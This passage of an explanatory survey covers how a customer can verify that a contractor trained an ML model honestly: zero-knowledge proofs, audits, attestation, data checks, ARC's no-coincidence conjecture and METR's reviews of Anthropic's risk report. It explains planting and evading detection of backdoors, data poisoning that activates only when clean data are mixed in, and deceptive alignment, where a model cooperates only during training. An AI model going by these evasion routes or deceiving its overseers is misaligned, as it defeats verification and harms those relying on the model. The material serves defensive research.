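*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead allows both the prover and the verifier to round. Its protocol sets two error thresholds, Δ₀ and a larger Δ. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is within Δ₀ of the exact one, and almost always rejects an output that is off by more than Δ.

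Running sum-check with rounded numbers would not achieve this. Suppose Snoogle's claimed sum is too large by 1. In the first round it can send a polynomial that is too large by 1/2 everywhere. The values at 0 and 1 then add up to the false total, and the remaining error is 1/2 whatever number the bank draws. Snoogle can halve the error again in every round, and after 20 rounds it is below one millionth, which the bank might mistake for rounding error. This trick fails in a finite field, where no error counts as small and the bank rejects any mismatch.

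Bitan and colleagues showed earlier in 2026 how to control such shrinking errors in sum-check. Das and colleagues extend the method to whole circuits of additions and multiplications. They choose the tolerance for each check by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output must still be visible at the end. This requires extra bits of precision, and the number in their theorem, log₂(Δ/Δ₀), grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. For a circuit with 100 layers, a billion gates and a 1% chance of error, the main term of the formula is about 55,000 bits before constants, while a standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 bits of precision. Fewer bits may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives only a sufficient number, but the theorem does not yet cover training as companies do it.

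Any tolerance also lets a cheating trainer alter the weights slightly. In the earlier Fourier network example, the key had length 20 and involved 100 coordinates. Snoogle could start from honest random weights and plant that key by moving each neuron's weight vector by at most 0.025, which changes each affected weight by at most a few thousandths. A proof that the delivered weights are right to within 0.01 would not rule this out.

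### Errors in the proof circuit

A proof system enforces only the equations that its programmers wrote, and a missing equation can let a false claim through. One example is the division that follows each multiplication. To prove that 37 divided by 10 rounds down to 3, Snoogle supplies the quotient 3 and the remainder 7, and the proof shows that 3 × 10 + 7 = 37. If the arithmetic is modulo 101 and nothing limits the remainder, Snoogle can instead supply the quotient 9 and the remainder 48, because 9 × 10 + 48 = 138, which is also 37 modulo 101. If the programmers require the remainder to be below 10 but forget to limit the quotient, Snoogle can supply 34 and 0, because 340 is also 37 modulo 101. The proof is sound only if both the quotient and the remainder are limited.

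Melissaris and colleagues found gaps of this kind in earlier proofs for machine learning. One method of comparing two numbers let a cheating prover reverse the result. For XGBoost, this would let Snoogle use a split that is not the best one and still pass verification. Xia and colleagues describe a different fault in a reworked version of a published prover for language models. Corrupted intermediate values were rejected, but the proof still passed when only the model's weights were changed. This happened because the code did not tie the weights to the claim.

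Each check makes proving slower, so programmers have a reason to leave checks out. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, studied two widely used frameworks for proofs of inference and found that up to 48.7% of the equations in a circuit were redundant. Removing them cut proving time by a third on average. But sometimes two checks are each redundant only because the other is present, so removing both is unsafe. If *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* lies between 0 and 10, then so does *y*, and vice versa. A programmer can safely delete either limit, but deleting both allows *x* = 50 and *y* = −40. Xue and colleagues' tool removes a check only if the remaining equations still imply it.

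The bank therefore has to audit the proof circuit too, but this is far easier than auditing a neural network. The circuit has a complete specification, which is to accept correct training steps and nothing else, so formal software verification methods apply to it.

### Certifying the random numbers

Even a flawless circuit does not stop the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the cheating trainer changes only the coins. Snoogle draws its weight vectors from the planted distribution, commits to them as its coins, and trains exactly as specified. It can then give a valid proof that model = *C*(data, coins). Garg and colleagues' soundness guarantee holds for any coins the trainer commits to, random or not. Inspecting the coins would not help the bank, because no efficient test can distinguish them from random ones.

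Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The simplest is for the bank to supply the coins, which Garg and colleagues' protocol allows. The bank could send a random 256-bit seed, and Snoogle would expand it with an agreed pseudorandom generator and convert the result into normally distributed weights by an agreed formula. The proof has to cover both operations. Snoogle must also commit to the data before it sees the seed, or it could choose data to suit the coins. But others who rely on the model, such as a regulator, would then have to trust the bank not to have planted something itself. Letting the bank know the coins can also harm privacy, because some training methods add random noise to protect the people in the data, and anyone who knows the noise can subtract it.

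Snoogle could instead prove that it sampled the coins correctly. To do so, it has to show that they came from a source outside its control, for example by deriving them from a public random value that appeared only after it had committed to the data. The coins alone can't prove this, because any particular string of coin flips is as likely as any other. If Snoogle can influence the source, it can resample until it gets coins it likes.

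In the last remedy, several parties flip the coins jointly. Suppose Snoogle commits to the string 0110, the bank replies with 1010, and Snoogle opens its commitment. They combine the strings by writing 1 wherever the two differ, which gives 1100. If either party chose at random, the result is random. Snoogle could also keep its string secret and prove in zero knowledge that it used the combined one, so the bank would never learn the coins. Goldwasser and colleagues propose having a group of servers run such a protocol, which works if at least one server is honest. Snoogle can still learn the result before the bank does and fake a system crash to force a restart, so the bank should limit the number of restarts.

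Some training procedures use no randomness. For example, the version of XGBoost that Melissaris and colleagues use is a fixed function of the data and settings, so Snoogle has no random numbers to tamper with.

### Which backdoors a complete proof excludes

Suppose the bank fixes the training procedure, Snoogle commits to the data before anyone draws the coins, the circuit has no gaps, and the delivered weights match the final commitment. Let *B* be any property of a model, such as having a short vector that reverses every answer. Let *p* be the largest probability with which honest training produces a model with property *B* from any data that Snoogle commits to. If Snoogle can start at most *k* times with fresh coins, then

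Pr[the bank accepts a model with property *B*] ≤ *kp* + ε,

where ε covers the chance of a false proof and any remaining bias in the coins.

This bound excludes every backdoor that requires departing from the procedure, even one that no efficient inspection of the weights could find. Snoogle can't add a signature check, edit the weights after training or replace the network with an obfuscated one. It can't plant a key in a Fourier network, because an honest network of the usual width almost never has one. In the 2026 embedding models, honest first layers have keys too, but if lattice problems are hard, Snoogle can't efficiently find one in a matrix it didn't choose.

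A trainer can use restarts to get a property that is unusual but not extremely rare among honest runs. If one honest run in a thousand approves a particular doubtful applicant, Snoogle could train about a thousand times and deliver a model that approves that applicant.

The proof does not rule out a backdoor that honest training would produce, and Snoogle could cause one by poisoning the data. It also does not remove the adversarial examples that honestly trained models have. If Snoogle proves only the fine-tuning, a backdoor already in the original model may survive. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the most serious limitation to be that the bank must know which training procedure to ask for. That is realistic when the bank is only renting computing power, but many customers hire a company like Snoogle for its expertise, and then Snoogle both chooses the procedure and proves that it was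 followed.

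## Evidence of training that costs less than a full proof

Proving a training run in zero knowledge is estimated to take from about a thousand to more than ten thousand times as much computation as the run itself, so researchers have looked for evidence that takes less. The kind that takes the least is a signed statement. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes statements that list the dataset versions, training code, settings and type of chip. Each statement also contains a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The bank can confirm that Snoogle signed the statement and that it refers to the exact model delivered, but not that the statement is true. To check that, someone has to repeat part of the training or watch it happen.

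### Saved checkpoints

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed checking a training run by repeating a small part of it. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps and records which examples it used at each step. The verifier loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the next checkpoint. It accepts if the distance is at most a tolerance δ. The verifier repeats only the stretches where the weights changed most, because a forger who skips training usually has to change the weights by a large amount between some checkpoints.

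The tolerance cannot be zero, because floating-point rounding varies between runs and the differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues repeated the training of a small image classifier from the same initial weights, with the same data in the same order. The two copies differed by about 0.1% of the distance between two unrelated models after one step, and by about 95% of that distance after all 78,000 steps. A verifier would therefore learn almost nothing from comparing only the final weights.

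However, a distance reduces millions of differences to one number, so many different sets of weights can pass, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. The distance is 1 if each of a million weights is off by 0.001, but also if a single weight is off by 1. A tolerance that allows for harmless rounding may therefore also allow a deliberate change. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) report in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that later researchers exploited this tolerance to forge logs that passed.

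The original guarantee would not have covered Snoogle anyway, because Jia and colleagues were concerned with forgers who want to do less work than honest training takes, and Snoogle would be willing to do more.

### Finding the first disputed step

Srivastava and colleagues remove the tolerance by making the auditor's weights identical to the trainer's. Their scheme is called optimistic because the customer accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor then repeats the whole run, and both sides keep hashes of the weights at regular intervals. If the final hashes differ, they search for the first disagreement.

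In a run of one million steps with a hash after each, the two sides first compare their hashes at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the disagreement began later, and otherwise it began by that step. Each comparison halves the range. Since 2^20 is more than one million, 20 rounds are enough to find a step where both sides started with the same weights but ended with different ones. A judge then has to repeat only that step.

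The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. This removes most of the differences between their chips, but two nearly equal values can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if they were rounding to whole numbers and the trainer's chip gave 2.4999 while the auditor's gave 2.5001, they would get 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. The auditor must copy only the choices made near a boundary. If the trainer had 2.0001 and the auditor had 1.9999, both would normally round to 2, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 1.

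With this method, three types of graphics processor (GPU) produced identical weights when training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step.

Snoogle could still choose how to round those few values and keep whichever resulting model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues think this would not let a trainer plant a backdoor of its choice, because every such model still results from the agreed data and settings, but they do not analyze this fully. In their tests, coarser rounding made the corrections unnecessary, which would also remove this choice.

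*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the order of every addition, so that different GPUs give identical results without a rounding record. This made a Llama model with 1 billion parameters about 60% slower. The customer hires at least two providers to do the same training and investigates only if their results differ. If each provider sends 100 hashes at a time, three rounds are enough to find the first disputed step among a million, and each provider has to repeat only about 1% of the run. A second search finds the first operation within that step on which they disagree, and the customer repeats only that operation. The customer gets the right model if at least one provider is honest, but may accept a wrong one if they all collude.

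Repeating the training exactly does not expose a backdoor in the random numbers, because the auditor reproduces the backdoor. A proof of training has the same limitation. Verde avoids this problem because the customer specifies the initial weights.

### Random audits and penalties

Repeating a whole training run at least doubles the computation. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a committee repeats only a random sample of stretches of the run, chosen after the trainer has committed to its saved weights. The committee allows for rounding differences between chips, as does *TAO* (2025), which sets a separate tolerance for each operation. The committee compares gradients instead of weights and checks how the differences are distributed, because a single distance can hide a large change to a few weights.

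Su and colleagues set the limits by repeating honest training on different GPUs. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed with knowledge of the limits. When they reused the limits with other datasets and GPUs, the committee wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest work. For the language model Qwen3, the audits added 14.3% to the computation. The method requires an honest majority on the committee and honest calibration of the limits, and it covers only cheating that shows up in the gradients.

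It also relies on a deposit that the trainer forfeits if caught. Suppose Snoogle tampers with one stretch of training out of 100 and the committee repeats five. The chance of detection is at most 5%, so cheating is profitable on average unless the penalty is more than 19 times the gain. A trainer who skips some of the work saves at most the cost of the training, but a hidden way to get loans approved could be worth far more.

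### Checking the claimed data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) ask whether a trainer used the data it declares. They note that a government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Their verifier instead receives a transcript containing the data, code and saved weights, and runs several checks that need less computation than repeating the training.

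One check requires the trainer to derive its random seed from a hash of the whole dataset and a 32-bit number of its choice. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data gives an unrelated seed, so the trainer cannot design examples to suit a known order. This rule would also stop Snoogle from planting a key in a Fourier network's random layer, since it could only try new seeds in the hope that one happened to produce a suitable layer.

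Another check relies on the way a model briefly memorizes data it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this by subtracting the model's loss on an example from its average loss on held-out data. On average, this difference is largest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example, then shrinks. If the data declared for a stretch of training show no such peak, the verifier reruns that stretch. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any reruns.

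In tests on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, the checks could detect transcripts that joined two separate runs, contained invented checkpoints or declared data that was not used in training. Data secretly added to the training set is harder to detect because the verifier cannot test for examples it has never seen. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions can go undetected and that the method cannot detect inserted backdoors. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data do not exist in advance.

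### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) moves the checking onto the trainer's own machine. A program called the attestor runs alongside training and signs a record of every step. Each record contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the step, hashes of the optimiser's state (the running averages that many training methods keep), hashes of the data, and a hash of the previous record. The signing key changes every time, so nobody can replace a record later without breaking the chain. The data hashes cover every passage of a fixed length, so a customer can ask whether a particular text was in the training data.

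After the trainer commits to the result of a step, a pseudorandom draw decides whether the attestor repeats that step. In the tests, the attestor repeated about 1% of steps. The customer only checks the chain of records and confirms that the delivered weights match a fingerprint in it, without doing any training.

The fingerprint has to be fast because the attestor computes it at every step. To do so, the attestor multiplies each row of weights by a few fixed random directions. Suppose a row has three weights and the only direction is (1, 2, 3). Changing a single weight always changes the result, but raising the first weight by 2 and lowering the second by 1 does not, because 2 − 2 = 0. With *l* random directions, a change to a row must alter at least *l* + 1 weights to leave the fingerprint the same.

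Liu and Sharma tested language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. In the main two-GPU tests, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap enough text for meaningful poisoning, but these attempts spread the altered text evenly over the run. If the fingerprint shows the effect of each altered step, repeating 1% of steps has about a 95% chance of catching at least one when 300 are altered, but only about a 10% chance when 10 are.

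The proven guarantee is much weaker for changes that the fingerprint misses, because the attestor then relies on comparing one randomly chosen weight when it repeats a step. If a hidden change affects 21 of 2 billion weights, the chance of catching it is about one in ten billion per step. Liu and Sharma searched for useful hidden changes to a 100-million-parameter model, and the fingerprint caught every change their search produced.

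The customer must also trust that Snoogle cannot tamper with the attestor, which holds its signing keys inside an obfuscated program on Snoogle's computer. Unlike iO, this practical obfuscation has no proof of security. Liu and Sharma had an AI agent, Kimi K3, attack the program for eight hours without success, but they did not commission a full professional audit. The failed attack is weak evidence that the program would withstand a company that could spend months trying to break it. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that replaces this trust with a cryptographic proof of the attestor's work, but it takes more computation.

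Liu and Sharma also assume that a trainer cannot hide much in the starting weights, because the verifier can inspect them. This assumption fails for the Fourier backdoor, so the bank would still have to supply the random seed.

### Trusting the chip

In hardware attestation, the chip acts as the attestor. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area meant to keep out even the machine's owner. According to Allen and colleagues, this environment can certify that a given program produced a given output from a given input. In a typical design, the manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key. The chip hashes the program it loads and signs that hash together with the result. The bank could then check that an approved training program produced the delivered weights. If the program also drew its random numbers inside the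 chip, Snoogle could not choose them.

The bank has to assume that the chip maker keeps no copies of the keys, vouches only for genuine chips and has designed the isolation correctly. A dishonest manufacturer, or anyone who extracted a key, could certify a training run that never took place. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose all protection if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs in trusted hardware remain exposed to some attacks through the chip's design or the host computer.

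| Method | What the customer trusts | What a cheating trainer must do | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The verifier | Keep its changes within the tolerance | Saved weights and some repeated stretches | ResNet-50, about 23 million parameters |
| Repetition with recorded rounding | At least one honest auditor | Exploit the rounding choices | Training 1.2–1.4 times as long, plus a full repeat if challenged | GPT-2, 117 million |
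| Verde | At least one honest provider | Collude with every other provider | At least two runs, each about 60% slower | Llama, 1 billion |
| OVIG | Most of the committee, and the calibration | Stay within the limits or escape the sample | 14.3% more computation | Qwen3 |
| Checks of claimed data | The verifier, who sees all data and weights | Make small additions in a few places | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated stretches | Pythia, 1 billion |
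| Training Witnesses | The obfuscated attestor | Break the attestor, escape the sample or evade the fingerprint | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and the chip's isolation | Extract a key or break the isolation | Some loss of speed | Not reported |

Nobody has tested Training Witnesses on the largest models. If its overhead stayed at 19% at that scale, a 100-day training run would take 119 days, while a full proof on the same chips would take centuries.

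### Regulators and treaties

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the rules in force and the main proposals as of April 2026. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. The US revoked an order with similar reporting thresholds in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing. Ansari found that all three approaches depended on developers to report their own computing figures, and that none included an independent technical way to check those figures.

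Ansari describes proposals for international agreements that go further, including a treaty with mutual verification and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These would need tools such as cryptographic proofs of training and meters inside chips, which Ansari rates among the least mature of 20 mechanisms. By one estimate, the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Cloud companies already keep billing and usage records that indicate how much computing each customer bought, but these do not cover privately owned machines.

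Ansari argues that a treaty needs tamper-evident hardware, as nuclear inspections do, not tamper-proof hardware. By that standard, random audits suit a treaty better than they suit the bank. A country that misreported half of a million-step run would have to falsify about 500,000 steps, and repeating a random 1% of the run would almost certainly expose it. A backdoor might need only a few altered steps, which the same audit could miss. But an audit can sample only declared runs. To find undeclared ones, inspectors would have to look for the data centres, for example by their heat in infrared images.

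## What honest training leaves uncertified

Suppose Snoogle gives the bank a perfect proof of training. The bank still does not know whether the model behaves well, because the proof rules out only properties that honest training rarely produces. If some dataset reliably teaches a network to approve a hidden group of applicants, Snoogle can commit to that dataset and train exactly as agreed.

### Which data, and whether they are harmless

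A commitment fixes Snoogle's data, and a proof can tie those data to the weights, but neither shows that the examples are accurate or harmless. Secure two-party computation, a heavier form of cryptography described by Alam and Saalmann, has the same gap. It would let the bank and Snoogle run the training jointly, as if a trusted third party were doing it for them. Snoogle could not depart from the agreed procedure or learn anything about the bank's data. But cryptographers define security here by comparing the real cheater with an ideal one, who follows every rule but can still choose its own inputs and decide when to quit. Snoogle can poison the data just by choosing its inputs, so even a perfectly secure protocol can train on whatever Snoogle submits.

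The bank could supply all the data itself, unless it hired Snoogle partly for its data. In that case, it has to inspect the data Snoogle committed to, and the obvious way is to screen the examples and discard the bad ones. But Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Screening also assumes that an example's harm doesn't depend on the rest of the training data, but in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where it does. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the replies that were plain lists of whole numbers, so the data contained no German. When they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these examples, it never answered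 ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. The model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

The poisoned data created a backdoor only when clean examples were added. Extra training does not explain this, because training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 examples, the rate was zero when the examples were all clean or all poisoned, and highest, at 58.7%, when 30% were poisoned.

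The same pattern appeared in three other settings. In one, the poisoned examples gave bird names that nobody has used since the 19th century, and the model began to write as if it lived then. In another, the examples showed a model gaming the test it was supposed to pass. In the third, a small classifier of handwritten digits was trained on data that included mislabelled digits with a white patch in the corner.

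| Behaviour | Trigger | Rate with poisoned data only | Rate with clean data added | Rate with clean data, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% | Low |
| Gives misaligned answers | A system prompt that asks only for a pass | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Reads other digits as 7 | A white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

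Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training could link the German habit to either one. They assume that the task is a much larger feature than the name, so linking the habit to it takes less change to the model. Suppose linking a fraction *u* of the habit to the task takes 50*u*² of change, and linking a fraction *v* to the name takes 1,500*v*². If *u* and *v* must add up to 1, the total change is smallest when the task gets 97% and the name 3%. Ordinary questions may mention Michael but contain no lists of numbers, so the habit hardly ever shows.

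The clean examples contain the task without the habit, which forces the model to attribute the habit to the name. With *n*ₚ poisoned examples and *n*꜀ closely matching clean ones, the name's share is

1 / (1 + 1,500/*n*ₚ + 1,500/(50 + *n*꜀)).

For 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, the formula gives 76%. The constants are illustrative, so the closeness to the measured 72% means little, but the formula reproduces the rise with more clean data and the peak at a mix of poisoned and clean data. It does not explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned the habit from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

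Suppose the bank buys data from two suppliers and tests each batch by training a small model on it. Both batches could pass, and a model trained on the combined data could still have a backdoor. Testing that model would reveal the backdoor only if the tester happened to use the trigger. A thorough tester might try a common name like Michael, but a poisoner could pick a much rarer trigger.

Nobody has proved that these poisoned data look clean to every efficient test, as cryptographic undetectability requires, and an auditor with the whole dataset can see that one name accompanies one source. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment. They suggest standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing data, but have not tested this. The evidence comes mostly from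 fine-tuning two small language models, and the increase in misaligned answers was modest.

This can happen by accident. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If the chemistry specialist had an unwanted habit, its outputs could act as the poison, the subject of chemistry as the trigger, and the other specialists' outputs as the clean data. Clarke and colleagues warn that the new model might then show the habit only in the faulty specialist's field, and that tests on other subjects would miss it.

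### When nobody planted anything

Christiano and colleagues are concerned about what researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only while it seems to be in training. Nobody holds a key to such a model, so it has no backdoor in the strict sense, but an auditor would face a similar problem. In Christiano and colleagues' analogy, the honest function in their run-time detection game represents a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function a deceptive one, the input distribution the training data, and the trigger an input on which the model stops cooperating. In both cases, the bad model behaves almost exactly like the good one on the inputs a tester is likely to draw.

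The limits on random testing therefore apply in full, because they do not depend on what caused a failure.

The white-box theorems do not carry over so easily to honest training, because their proofs rely on a randomly drawn secret. The Fourier backdoor is hard to find because Snoogle draws its weights from exactly the distribution in the lattice assumption. Gradient descent uses no secret key, and nobody has shown that it produces weights from any distribution known to be hard to analyse. A deceptive model learns to recognise its trigger condition from the data, the starting weights and the training procedure, and an auditor might be able to examine all three.

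Christiano and colleagues similarly consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like the iO construction that defeats run-time defences. They suggest that access to the whole training process might be enough to detect a deceptive model's trigger, however confusing its weights are, just as the attacker's original key would expose the backdoor in that construction.

Proofs of training can also help an auditor who is looking for the origin of a behaviour in the training data. The auditor needs to know that the data are the ones used to train the model, because a developer with something to hide might supply others. A proof of training would confirm this, but the auditor would still have to do the analysis.

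None of this shows that an ordinary network is easy to interpret. Christiano and colleagues think it much more plausible that training could obfuscate a model in some informal sense, spreading the mechanism through the weights so that nobody can work out what it does. Bad inputs can also be hard to find even when nobody planted them. Collisions in honestly trained embedding models of the 2026 type are an example, though they do little harm because an attacker can't find them either.

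A deceptive model would be more dangerous because its trigger would arise when the model is put to use, without an attacker to supply it. But the trigger would also be easier to look for, since it must be something that really occurs in use and that the model can recognise. Testers can try to imitate such conditions, whereas they have no realistic chance of guessing a random 128-bit string. The exception would be a condition that testers cannot fake. If a model stopped cooperating only after seeing a message signed with some company's secret key, the company could produce that message and the testers couldn't, so the argument of the signature theorem would apply even though nobody had planted the check. Gradient descent seems unlikely to build an exact signature check by small adjustments, but a model that can run code could perform the check without having it in its weights.

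### The no-coincidence conjecture

The cryptographic theorems leave open whether a network that nobody tampered with must have a checkable reason for behaving as it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did their work, has tried to turn this question into mathematics. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's observation that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason. For example, mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π, though nobody has proved it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, they would expect somebody to find out why.

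ARC's version concerns reversible circuits, which take 3*n* bits and return 3*n* bits. Each gate can be run backwards, so no two inputs give the same output. A circuit has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

A circuit with no particular structure is extremely unlikely to have property *P*. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too, so we would expect about 1,024 such inputs. The probability of finding none is about e^(−1,024), or 10^−445, and for general *n* it is about e^(−2^*n*). Some circuits do have the property, though. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns the final zeros into ones.

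The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier *V*, which receives a circuit and a string of advice, meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property *P*, there is some advice, of length polynomial in the size of the circuit, that makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice makes *V* accept.

The advice is meant to point out the structure that explains the property. For the circuit that flips every bit, the advice could simply be a statement that it does so. To make "random" precise, ARC suggests circuits with *n*² layers of *n* gates, where each gate acts on three randomly chosen bits and is one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

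ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit always outputs 1, but this made the problem too easy because *V* could ignore the advice and test the circuit on a few random inputs. Property *P* avoids this. With *n* = 128, a random circuit has around 2^128 inputs that violate *P*, but a tester who tries inputs ending in zeros would find one only about once in 2^128 attempts. *V* therefore can't distinguish random circuits from those that satisfy *P* by sampling, just as the bank can't find Snoogle's signature backdoor that way.

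The second condition is deliberately weak, in that ARC asks *V* to reject only 99% of random circuits. Deciding whether a circuit has property *P* is at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. To see why, split the input into three blocks of *n* bits. Let the circuit return its input unchanged if the first block satisfies the formula, and flip every bit in the last block otherwise. An input that ends in *n* zeros then gives an output that ends in *n* zeros exactly when its first block is a solution, so the circuit has property *P* exactly when the formula has no solution. If *V* had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt because it would mean that every formula without a solution has a short proof of that fact.

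*V* must therefore accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2*n* with no visible pattern. The expected number of violating patterns in those 2*n* bits is only about 1, so the circuit has property *P* with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The circuits that have *P* may have no other structure that explains it. *V* must still accept them, so it has to treat the unchanged first *n* bits as sufficient evidence, and it will then also accept the 63% that lack *P*. The advice therefore makes *P* plausible but does not prove it.

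Cryptography does not obviously refute the conjecture, because the advice may contain secrets. If someone obfuscates a circuit that flips every bit, a reader may be unable to tell what it does. The advice could consist of the original circuit and the random numbers used to obfuscate it, and *V* could check this advice by repeating the obfuscation and comparing the result with the obfuscated circuit. The conjecture requires only that good advice exists, so it could hold even if an auditor could not find that advice.

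### What its truth or falsity would mean

If the conjecture is true, a suitable *V* would be something like a proof checker for plausible arguments. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants such arguments for neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random one does, which is also too surprising to be an accident, and ARC hopes to find the structure responsible. People would not have to understand the explanations, as long as a program could use them to estimate how often a network fails or to flag an answer the network reached in an unusual way. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the hope of building the explanation while a model trains, so that nobody has to find the advice afterwards and developers can notice deceptive alignment and train against it.

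If the conjecture is false, some circuits have a very surprising property with no short, checkable explanation. The Alignment Research Center says this might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and lead it to change its research direction. It accepts that the exact statement might be false for an uninteresting technical reason, but thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false.

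Even if the conjecture is true, it would not give the bank a certificate against Snoogle. *V* has to reject most random circuits, but a cheating trainer's circuit is designed rather than random. The conjecture allows *V* to accept a circuit that flips every bit with one secret exception. It is therefore much more relevant to faults that nobody designed than to backdoors.

The conjecture still appears to be open in late 2026. ARC thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. Researchers might still find a particular *V* that seems to work. Under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

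The conjecture also starts from the assumption that random circuits almost never have property *P*. ARC's Jacob Hilton considers this very likely, since it is a weak consequence of the belief that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations, but he says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the assumption were false. Eric Neyman, also of ARC, reports that in experiments with small circuits, those with the property had very obvious structure. This is mildly encouraging, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to find.

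### How developers' assurances fare under review

Developers already make claims about how their models behave without such tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Another is that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is low. Anthropic lists as a limitation that this context-specific misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

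METR reviewed this case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess is that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026. They think so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

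METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) is a similar case. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A cryptographic proof could help most with the doubt about monitoring. Anthropic could commit to its monitoring program and a set of recorded incidents, then prove in zero knowledge what fraction of the incidents the program caught, without publishing either the program or the incidents. METR would have to agree on what counts as an incident and would need other evidence that the set was complete.

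Secrecy is an obstacle in these reviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. A zero-knowledge proof, which is designed for this kind of situation, could show the public that the hidden figures are genuine, but not which interpretation is right.

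Anthropic also claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and that its training processes were somewhat unlikely to produce hidden misalignment. A full proof of training would support the first claim by ruling out edits to the weights and departures from the procedure, but it would not rule out poisoned data. It would support the second claim only by confirming which processes Anthropic used.

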